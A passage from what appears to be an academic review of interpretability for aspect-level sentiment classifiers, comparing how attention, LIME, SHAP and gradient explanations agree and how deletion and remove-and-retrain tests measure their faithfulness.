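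Some disagreement may also come from random sampling. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran LIME and KernelSHAP repeatedly on the same models and inputs. With too few samples, each method gave noticeably different scores from one run to the next. Captum, a widely used library, defaulted to 50 samples for LIME and 25 for KernelSHAP, which was too few for many of the models. The earlier studies mostly avoided this by using many more samples or continuing until the scores settled.

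Müller and colleagues also trained 20 LSTMs on the news data, varying only the random starting values. The pairs of methods that disagreed most changed from model to model, and changed more across datasets and measures. Two methods that agree on one trained model may therefore disagree after retraining.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Saliency methods still disagree on newer models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on DeBERTa-v3, a transformer with about 400 million parameters. The model was given a medical abstract and a statement about its topic, and predicted whether the abstract supported the statement. This resembles giving BERT a review and a question about an aspect.

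Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared the top 20 tokens of each pair of methods with the Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 0.27, which corresponds to eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and attention times gradient agreed least, at 0.19. They conclude that methods agree more on topics that the model classifies well, which seems to contradict the finding that easy texts have low agreement. But they compared the methods on only five abstracts, one per topic, which is too few to show which finding is right.

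*Contrast-CAT* (2025) instead uses tau to compare one method's rankings for two different classes. Tau was close to 1 for raw attention and attention rollout, so these methods rank the words almost identically whichever class they are explaining. In a model with a single attention layer, tau for the attention weights would be exactly 1, because each word has only one weight. Several methods that combine attention with gradients scored below 0.05. A high tau isn't always a fault. In a model with one score that separates positive from negative, each word's contributions to the two classes are equal and opposite, so a correct ranking by absolute size would be the same for both.

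*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compares raw attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words on the output and may be a more suitable comparison for attention. In a preliminary look at selected sentences, the correlations between the two were weak and inconsistent.

Agreement can be higher when researchers score a model's internal features instead of its input words. On film-review sentences, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among integrated gradients, another gradient method and SHAP. The weights of the classifier that used these features had almost no correlation with any of the three (0.04 at most). As with attention, the size of a weight was a poor predictor of the other methods'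 scores.

None of these studies measured agreement between saliency methods on a neural aspect-level model. *Explainable Multilingual Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis for Tourism Using SHAP and LIME* comes closest. It compared SHAP with the coefficients of a logistic regression on tourism reviews, and for most labels the two lists of the ten most important features shared seven or eight. We would expect high agreement here because logistic regression adds up its features before converting the total into a probability. The lists also rank features over the whole dataset instead of explaining single reviews. For BERT, Wagner and Foster found moderate agreement when they compared LIME and gradient scores with opinion words that people had marked, but they did not compare the two methods with each other.

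## Deletion tests and their disputed results

Deletion tests compare an explanation with the model's behavior when words are removed from the input. Comparing attention with other saliency methods doesn't show which of them, if any, describes the model. Attention has usually done poorly on deletion tests, but researchers dispute what the results mean, because a prediction can change for reasons other than the loss of an important word.

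### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flips

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that have since become standard. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the review x, and let r be the rationale, meaning the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

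A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without it, and a low sufficiency score, because the model loses little confidence when it has only the rationale. Both measures use the label the model originally predicted, whether or not it was correct.

Saliency methods score every word, so the tester must decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results:

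AOPC = [1 / (|B| + 1)] Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without the top k%)]

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, and |B| is the number of percentages, here five. The extra 1 in the divisor counts the case where nothing is removed, which adds zero to the sum. These percentages suit long documents better than single sentences. In a seven-word sentence, the top 1%, 5% and 10% are each less than one word. If the tester rounds up, three of the five results come from removing the same single word.

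A third measure, based on decision flips, is the fraction of a text's words that the tester must remove, starting from the top of the ranking, to change the predicted label. A smaller fraction is better, and the score is 1 if the label never changes.

We can apply all three measures to "Great food but the service was dreadful!" with "food" as the aspect, using the one-hop model and invented word scores from earlier. That model labels the food positive with a probability of 0.51. The table compares two word rankings. The ranking by attention starts with "great" and "dreadful", and the ranking by signed contribution starts with "great" and "but".

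| Measure | Attention | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, one word | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Comprehensiveness, two words | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Average comprehensiveness | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Sufficiency, one word | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Sufficiency, two words | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| Average sufficiency | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Fraction removed before the label flips | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The rankings tie on decision flips because removing "great" is enough to change the label. Attention does worse on the other two measures because it ranks "dreadful" second. Removing "dreadful" as well takes away the main evidence against the positive label, so the probability of that label goes back up from 0.29 to 0.48. The sufficiency scores are negative because the model gives the positive label a higher probability for "great" alone than for the whole sentence.

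### Removing attention weights until the label flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again to see whether its decision flipped. They did not delete any words, and the hidden states stayed the same, so a remaining state could still contain information about a word whose own weight was zero. Their experiment therefore tests only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it averages.

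They trained models to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each task had five or ten classes. Some models attended directly to words, while others first combined the words into sentence vectors and then attended to those vectors.

The first experiment compared removing the largest weight with removing another one chosen at random. For sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the largest weight changed the label but removing the random one did not. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed it. The largest weight tended to matter more than a random one, but it rarely decided the label alone, even though these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer.

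In the second experiment they removed weights from the top of a ranking until the label flipped. They compared four rankings:

- attention weights
- random order
- the gradient of the top label's probability with respect to each attention weight
- attention multiplied by that gradient

In all 16 models with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking flipped the label with fewer removals were at least 1.6 times as numerous as those where the attention ranking did. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. This is better evidence against attention than a low correlation between two methods, because it does not depend on gradients being a good explanation in general. If removing three weights flips the label and attention's ranking needs ten, then a smaller set was enough and attention did not rank it first.

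The number of weights that had to be removed to flip a label depended heavily on the encoder. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their label until Serrano and Smith had removed a large share of the weights. Labels flipped sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix information only between nearby words, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, removing weights in order of attention flipped labels about as quickly as removing them in order of gradient, or more quickly, although ranking by the product of the two often required even fewer removals. This is unsurprising, because in a one-layer linear model that product is the word's contribution. By analogy, ranking by attention should work better in the deep memory network, which has no encoder, than in ATAE-LSTM.

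In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted the words themselves, using five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. Deleting the word with the most attention changed 8.4% of predicted labels on average with one attention formula and 5.4% with another. Deleting the top word by attention times gradient changed 11.7% and 8.2%, respectively. The two studies remove different things, but in both, removing the top item by attention seldom changes the predicted label.

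### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the rationale for each label, so DeYoung and colleagues could measure both plausibility and faithfulness for the same explanations. On five of the datasets, their model passed each text through BERT, then an LSTM, then a single attention layer. They ranked the input tokens by attention, gradients, LIME and random scores. The table gives the averaged results for three of these five datasets.

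| Measure and data | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Comprehensiveness, fact-checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Comprehensiveness, inference between sentences | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Sufficiency, film reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Sufficiency, fact-checking | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
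| Sufficiency, inference between sentences | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

Attention clearly beat random scores on film reviews, the only sentiment data in the benchmark. On fact-checking it was hardly better than random, and on inference its sufficiency was worse than random. On film reviews attention also matched the human rationales best, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness, so its scores better predicted the effect of deletion.

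LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it calculates its scores by removing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched directly for the rationale with the best score. They started from random sets of words, tried small changes and kept those that improved the score. With the same number of model runs as LIME, usually 1,000 per explanation, their method beat it by up to 12.9 percentage points on sufficiency and 20.8 on comprehensiveness. Even a search that only tried random sets of words and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

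A rationale found this way scores well by construction. If a developer cares about deletion itself, the search gives a better answer than a heatmap. But a developer who uses deletion to measure faithfulness in general also needs to know whether the model's response to incomplete text is informative.

### Reviews with missing words

The usual objection to deletion tests is that a model may lose confidence simply because the shortened text is unlike anything in its training data. Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument. When a tester removes a word from the input of one trained model and the prediction changes, the removal clearly caused the change, but it is unclear why the model responds to incomplete text as it does.

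One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask token, and the model predicts a label for the mask alone. The model never saw the mask during this training, so its prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Every importance score for this model is calculated from that prediction, so the scores partly reflect those factors, while readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

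Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when words were hidden from the transformer's attention or replaced with mask tokens. On film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens did. A comprehensiveness score therefore depends partly on how the tester removes the words.

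Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well, by adding a copy of every training example with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts. LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points on the five datasets they report in detail. They take this as a sign that strange inputs had inflated the earlier scores.

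Training a model on incomplete texts can also change how saliency methods rank. For inference between sentences, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0 percentage points, where lower is better). On the model trained with incomplete texts, LIME did better (27.1 against 31.0).

An older remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), comes from image recognition. Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They mask the 10% of words that a saliency method ranks highest in every text, train a new model on the masked data, and repeat this for larger shares. If accuracy falls further than it does with random masking, the saliency method's top-ranked words contain information that matters for the task. Wagner and Foster also retrained their aspect-level classifiers on reviews with some words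 hidden.

Retraining makes the incomplete texts familiar, but each score comes from a new model that may use words the original did not. Retraining also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot check the explanation of a single review. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids both problems by training once on partly masked text and testing that same model. It also checks whether each masked input still resembles the model's training data. The result applies only to the model trained this way, so a developer would have to deploy that model, not just test it.

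### Words that can replace each other

Suppose a model labels the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." as positive. Madsen and colleagues use this example to show how one redundant word can hide the importance of another. If the model relied only on "great", a faithful explanation would highlight only "great". But if researchers then masked "great" and retrained the model, it could learn to use "liked" instead. Accuracy would stay high, and the correct explanation would look unfaithful.

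The same problem arises without retraining if either word alone is enough for the original model's prediction. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that adds 0.7 to its output if at least one of two words is present, and 0.3 if at least one of two other words is. Removing any single word leaves the output unchanged. Averaged over every removal step, from one word to all four, the best possible ranking gets a comprehensiveness of only 0.6. If the model instead adds each amount only when both words of the pair are present, the best ranking gets 0.925.

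Madsen and colleagues fix this by recalculating the importance scores after every round of masking. Once "great" is masked and the model retrained, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, and the next round masks it. They tested this on artificial data in which 4 of 16 features were informative and could replace each other. Recalculating gave results identical to removing the features in the correct order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

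They then applied the recursive version to eight datasets, using an LSTM with attention and the transformer RoBERTa. No saliency method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and was rarely worth it. On medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that the gradient was faithful at all.

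Recalculation changes what the test evaluates. A user of a sentiment model sees one heatmap, but the recursive score depends on a series of them. A method could get credit for finding "liked" in the second round even though the word never appeared in the heatmap the user saw.

### Scores from different models

It is tempting to compare the comprehensiveness of attention in two models and conclude that the one with the higher score has more faithful attention. Edin and colleagues show why this can fail, even with perfect explanations. Take two models that add up the effects of four words:

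| Model | Effects of the four words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Each model's explanation gives the true effects of the words. The second model still scores better on both measures because it relies mostly on one word, so its output falls sooner as words are deleted.

Trained networks have similar differences. Edin and colleagues tried every possible removal order on short Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model and poor for the second. They propose to rescale each score between its limits:

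normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The amount of computation depends on the length of the text. A seven-word sentence has 5,040 removal orders, but these involve only 128 different subsets of words, so 128 runs of the model are enough. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. With BERT, this took around a minute for 100 words on one data-center processor, though models trained on one news dataset needed a much wider search.

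Normalizing the scores often changed which model ranked higher. On the news data, Kendall's tau between the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalization was only 0.25. The rankings of saliency methods within a model changed much less, with tau between 0.81 and 0.99 across the datasets. Normalization would therefore probably have little effect on the ERASER comparison of attention with LIME. A claim that one aspect-level architecture has more faithful attention than another would need normalized scores.

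Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared such scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The drop in LIME's comprehensiveness after training on incomplete texts may therefore be partly due to a change in the highest possible score. This problem affects the reversal between LIME and Anchors less, because the two methods are compared within each model.

### Measures that rank the methods differently

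*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses four saliency methods to explain one prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME is the best of the four and leave-one-out the worst when they are scored by the fraction of words removed before the label flips, but the two swap places when the metric is sufficiency.

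To choose between measures, they checked how often each one ranks a real saliency method above random scores. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using BERT and a convolutional network on film reviews and news. The table shows averages across the datasets.

| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
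| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the drop for each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction removed before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Label flips after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last measure does so badly because removing one word rarely flips the label, so both explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were the most accurate on average and required little computation. But in about a quarter of the comparisons, these two measures did not score the real method higher. They are therefore usable for averages over many texts but unreliable for judging a single explanation.

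Telling a real method from random scores is also easier than choosing between two real methods, which is the usual task for researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that real methods are more faithful than random ones, and two of their methods, LIME and leave-one-out, themselves work by removing words. The experiment may therefore favor deletion measures somewhat. Deletion scores can also miss errors of sign, where an explanation gives the wrong direction for a word's effect. Liu and colleagues compared four existing measures with their violation test and found that none could detect these errors.

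### Controlled and valid deletion in 2026

Some newer tests keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's importance score and otherwise set it to zero, instead of using all-or-nothing deletion. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this approach. When a saliency method gives high scores to many words, the test keeps more of the text, which makes the prediction easier to preserve.

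The soft version of sufficiency can favor methods that keep more words. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and raw attention kept 17. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.052 for attention. The ordinary tests don't have this flaw, because they remove the same share of words for every method.

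Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. They tested Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets, covering classification and open-ended writing. Last-layer attention now beat random scores on sufficiency, averaging 0.49 and 0.46 for the two models, against 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. On comprehensiveness it had no clear advantage (0.77 and 0.51 against 0.78 and 0.50), and on film-review sentences it did worse than random with both models.

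Huang and Chan also found that saliency methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. This may be because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order, but they could not tell which. Their correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it still sets embeddings to zero, so the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

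Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the problem of unfamiliar inputs part of the definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an explanation, relative to a chosen set of interventions such as masking words:

- **Agreement:** the importance scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model has been trained to handle the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

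The language model Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, with the masked share varying from none of the text to all of it. A masked word is therefore a familiar input, and the change in output when a tester masks one reflects something the model learned. This satisfies validity for masking, but the tester still has to measure whether a given set of importance scores satisfies agreement.

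Under this definition, attention in an older model, such as an ATAE-LSTM trained only on complete reviews, could not be faithful with respect to deletion, even if it predicted the effect of every deletion correctly. That standard is sensible for people building a new model, but less helpful to someone explaining an existing one, because training it on incomplete reviews would produce a different model. For an existing model, I would still use deletion, but compare several ways of removing words and put little trust in a result that depends on the method used.

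### Deletion when a review has several aspects

Apart from Wagner and Foster's retraining study, none of these experiments used aspect-level models, where deletion raises further problems. The first is that the deleted word may be the aspect itself. If BERT receives a question about the food followed by the review, removing "food" from the question leaves the model with nothing specific to answer. In tasks that pair a question with a document, Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question, and the same rule makes sense here.

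The aspect word often appears in the review itself. Deleting "food" from the example leaves "Great but the service was dreadful!", and a drop in confidence may only show that the model used the word to connect "great" with the food. The memory network gives the aspect word no attention weight, so a comparison with LIME is unfair unless LIME has to skip that word too. Testers could report results with and without the aspect word in the review.

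If a model separates aspects properly, deleting the opinion words for one aspect should not change its prediction for another. In the worked example, deleting "dreadful" raises the probability that the food is positive from 0.51 to 0.68. This is a fault in the model, which uses an opinion about the service to judge the food. A faithful explanation of the food prediction should therefore include "dreadful", with a negative sign. Testers should measure the effect of deleting each aspect's opinion words separately, because a single comprehensiveness score combines these effects.

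Most sentences in the SemEval data express the same sentiment towards every aspect, which creates another kind of redundancy. If "great" is deleted from "Great food and friendly service", a model might still label the food positive because of "friendly". Low comprehensiveness for "great" could then mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model confuses the aspects. Sentences with opposing opinions distinguish these possibilities better, because the remaining opinion word supports a different label.

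A model's default prediction, the label it gives an empty text, can also distort the results. Chan and colleagues point out that this label is less likely to flip. Most training labels for food are positive, so a model may keep predicting positive for the food however many words the tester removes. Predictions for reviews that are negative about the food would flip more easily, even if the explanations were equally good.

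Deletion tests are even harder to interpret for the neutral label. In the 2014 data, this label means that the review expresses no sentiment towards the aspect, so the reason for the label is the absence of opinion words. There may be no words whose deletion would make the model less confident, and low comprehensiveness would then not be evidence against the explanation. Averaging comprehensiveness over all three polarities would count these cases as failures.

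## A deletion test on aspect-level reviews with retraining

In 2023 Wagner and Foster ran a deletion test on an aspect-level model, training a new classifier for each way of hiding words. They compared LIME with a gradient method and with opinion words marked by people. They did not include attention, but their results are the closest available guide to how it might do on this task.

### How the experiment worked

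Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the remove-and-retrain method (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with an average value. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while networks trained on the altered ones reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs rather than from lost information.

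Wagner and Foster applied the method to the English laptop and restaurant reviews from SemEval 2016. Along with the question about the aspect, BERT received the domain (laptop or restaurant). They went through these steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full sentences.
2. Score every word in the training, development and test sentences by its importance to the label that this classifier predicts.
3. Select the top 25%, 50% or 75% of the words as the rationale.
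4. Replace either the rationale or all the other words with mask tokens, in all three sets.
5. Train a new BERT classifier on the masked sentences and measure its accuracy on the masked test sentences.

"Great food but the service was dreadful!" has eight tokens, so a 25% rationale is two tokens. The question always stayed visible. Wagner and Foster repeated the experiment with twelve random seeds and averaged the accuracies. The test set has about 1,660 cases, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 17 cases.

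LIME used 10,000 masked versions of each sentence. The gradient method was gradient times input, with each word scored by the length of its resulting vector. Wagner and Foster ranked LIME's scores by absolute size, and the gradient scores had no sign because they were lengths, so either method's rationale could include words that counted against the label.

### LIME and gradient rationales

The classifier reached 84.6% with full sentences and 69.3% with every word of the review masked. In the masked condition it could still use the domain, the aspect and the number of mask tokens, and it scored 3.5 points higher than always answering "positive" (65.8%). The words of the review added 15.3 points, so the other results are best read on a scale from 69.3% to 84.6%.

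| Words selected | Only these visible: LIME | Gradient | Random | Only these masked: LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.6% | 79.3% | 72.2% | 69.3% | 75.1% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 81.2% | 68.4% | 69.7% | 71.9% |

The left half of the table shows the results for sufficiency. A quarter of the words, when chosen by LIME, recovered 13.3 of the 15.3 points, compared with 10.0 when chosen by the gradient method and 2.9 when chosen at random. At half the words or more, LIME and the gradient method were about equal.

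The right half tests comprehensiveness. Masking the quarter of words LIME ranked highest lowered accuracy to the level of a fully masked review, so the other three quarters contained almost nothing the new classifier could use. When the gradient method's top quarter was masked instead, the remaining words still raised accuracy 5.8 points above that level.

Wagner and Foster conclude that both methods produce faithful rationales and that LIME's are more comprehensive. They suggest that the gradient method gives middling scores to some informative words. The gradient method also selected aspect words such as "food" and "service" more often than LIME did, which leaves less room for opinion words in a short rationale.

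Redundancy is another possible reason, since LIME removes many words at once and so has a better chance of finding words that can replace each other. Hooker and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as good evidence that the removed inputs mattered to the original model, but accept that accuracy can hold steady for more than one reason. LIME's 69.3% is therefore stronger evidence for LIME than the gradient method's 75.1% is against the gradient method.

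### The words that people marked

The human rationales come from *Sentiment Expression Boundaries in Sentiment Polarity Classification* (Kaljahi and Foster, 2018). Annotators who knew the polarity for each aspect marked the words that expressed the opinion about it, which could include phrases such as "a lemon". A sentence about two aspects has a separate marking for each.

The two annotators aimed for short phrases that made sense on their own. On the sentences that both marked, their agreement was 86.3 F1 for laptops and 90.6 F1 for restaurants. F1 combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words that are selected. Most disagreements were about how far a phrase extended, for example whether "in my household" belonged with "No more Apple devices".

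Wagner and Foster used these markings in the same retraining test.

| Words the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | 84.6% |
| Only the opinion words for this aspect | 90.1% |
| Only the opinion words for all aspects | 87.5% |
| All except the opinion words for this aspect | 78.1% |
| All except the opinion words for any aspect | 72.8% |
| None | 69.3% |

Hiding the opinion words for the aspect in question lowered the score by 6.5 points, and also hiding those for the other aspects lowered it by another 5.3. The two conditions differ only in sentences with more than one aspect, which are about 15% of the total, so the additional drop within those sentences must be much larger than 5.3 points.

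This shows that another aspect's opinion words are useful for predicting the label, as one would expect when most sentences express the same sentiment throughout. It shows less clearly that the original classifier used them, because the classifier that scored 78.1% was trained without the target aspect's opinion words and had to learn from the remaining words.

Adding the other aspects' opinion words lowers accuracy from 90.1% to 87.5%, although the opinion words for the aspect being judged are visible both times. Even a classifier trained on these inputs could not fully separate the aspects when the question specified which one to judge. Only a deletion test on the original classifier would show whether it has the same fault.

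### Empty spans and the neutral label

The 90.1% may be too high because the masks could have revealed some of the labels. Kaljahi and Foster marked no words in neutral sentences that express no opinion, such as "We had lunch in that restaurant last week." When only the marked words are visible, such a sentence contains only mask tokens. A new classifier can learn that this pattern means neutral without using any words.

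Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyzed this problem for images. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation selects the object, and removing it leaves a gap on the same side, so a retrained classifier can get the answer from the position of the gap. In their notation,

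I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. C is the label, M is the pattern of masked positions and x′ is the masked input. The term on the left is everything the input reveals about the label, which limits the accuracy of a retrained classifier. The tester wants only the first term on the right, the information in the visible content. The second is the information in the pattern itself. The third would offset it, but it is zero when the pattern can be read directly from the input, as it can with mask tokens.

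For images, Rong and colleagues fill the gaps with noisy values estimated from neighboring pixels, which makes the pattern hard to detect. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this method depends on properties of images and does not work on other data.

The empty spans make up 3.4% of the test cases, or about 56. Even if the full-sentence classifier got all of these wrong and the new one got them all right, they would account for 3.4 of the 5.5 points gained, so at least 2.1 points must come from sentences with marked words.

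However, the pattern can help with those sentences too. Only about 2% of the cases with marked words are neutral, so the classifier can treat a visible word as a sign of an opinion. That could stop it from labelling "It's a lemon" neutral. The words themselves may therefore have contributed less than 2.1 points.

There is good evidence that the classifiers learned to use these patterns. Accuracy was still 3.5 points above the fully masked level when the opinion words for every aspect were masked. Wagner and Foster attribute 3.1 of those points to neutral cases, where the absence of masks may have revealed the label. Kaljahi and Foster had already noticed in 2018 that models given the marked spans seemed to associate a missing span with neutral.

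A simple control would be to replace every visible word with the same placeholder and train a classifier on the result. Its accuracy would show how well the pattern alone predicts the label. Another would be to leave out the sentences with empty spans from both training and testing, but Wagner and Foster report neither control.

The annotators knew the polarity, which could also have raised the score. If a review calls a room "small but cozy" and the label is positive, an annotator might mark only "cozy". The selection then contains information about the label that the sentence alone does not.

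Kaljahi and Foster's experiments suggest that the benefit comes from the human selection. When they gave the marked spans as an extra input to a network combining an LSTM with a convolutional layer, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 83.7% on laptops and from 84.5% to 89.9% on restaurants. When they instead trained it to predict the spans and the polarity together, it scored 76.0% and 84.7%, about the same as without spans. A system that has to find the opinion words itself may therefore gain much less than the 90.1% suggests.

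### Overlap between human and automatic rationales

Wagner and Foster also measured how closely the automatic rationales matched the human ones, ignoring function words such as "the". The best F1 scores for LIME and the gradient method were only slightly above 60.6, the score for selecting every word.

One reason is that each rationale had to be a fixed share of the sentence, while the human spans vary in length. Most cover less than 30% of the sentence, but about a quarter cover at least half. Suppose a sentence has eight content words, two of them marked, and a method ranks those two first. The ranking is perfect, and a two-word rationale has an F1 of 100, but a four-word rationale has an F1 of 67 because half of its words are unmarked.

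When Wagner and Foster chose the length that gave the best match for each sentence, F1 rose to 81.1 for the gradient method and 84.2 for LIME. They infer that fixed lengths are unsuitable for matching human spans. This seems right, but using the human answer to choose the length would raise the score of any ranking. If one word in an eight-word sentence is marked, a random ranking averages an F1 of 20 at a fixed length of four words and 46 at the best length. Wagner and Foster don't report a score for random rankings, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects good rankings.

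The rationales also differ in shape. People marked a single unbroken phrase in 82.4% of cases. At 50% length, fewer than 10% of the automatic rationales were unbroken, and more than half had over three separate pieces. Forcing LIME to select whole phrases might improve the match, but Wagner and Foster warn that it could make the explanations less faithful.

### What retraining measures

Wagner and Foster are only partly right to argue that retraining changes how sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured but not what they measure. The standard versions test whether one model keeps its own prediction, while retraining tests whether a new model can find the correct label. If the original classifier wrongly called the food negative because of "dreadful", a faithful rationale would include "dreadful", and the test would penalize that rationale if the word led the new classifier to the same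 mistake.

The human rationales show that the two questions can have very different answers. The annotators marked words without consulting the classifier, yet those words alone gave higher accuracy than any other rationale or the full sentence. This sufficiency score cannot mean that the original classifier relied on those words alone. On comprehensiveness, the human words did worse than LIME's top quarter, since accuracy was 78.1% after masking the human words and 69.3% after masking LIME's.

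Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found something similar with images. They altered importance maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that an explanation contains more information about the model.

Wagner and Foster acknowledge that the score also depends on task difficulty, the amount of training data and chance differences between training runs. They advise comparing each result with the results for full sentences and random words. On that basis, I would trust the large differences at 25% length.

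### Attention in a retraining test

Wagner and Foster left attention out because Jain and Wallace, among others, had urged caution about it. They also cite a later study by Chrysostomou and Aletras in which gradient-based rationales were more faithful than attention-based ones in seven of eight settings. To include attention, they would also have had to decide how to combine the weights from BERT's 144 attention heads into one score per word. Leaving it out was a reasonable way to limit the experiment, but it leaves open whether attention weights are faithful in aspect-level models.

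The closest retraining test of attention is by Madsen and colleagues, who used an LSTM with a single attention layer on other tasks. They score each method by how much further accuracy falls than with random masking, averaged over all the shares of words masked. A score of 100% means accuracy drops at once to the fully masked level, and 0% means the method does no better than random.

| Data | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
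|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7% | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| Full film reviews | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Inference between sentences | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |

Attention beat random masking on all three and was the best method on inference. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, but it is unclear from their results how faithful it would be in aspect-level models. The aspect-level task resembles film-review sentiment, where integrated gradients did better than attention, but it also takes two inputs, as inference does.

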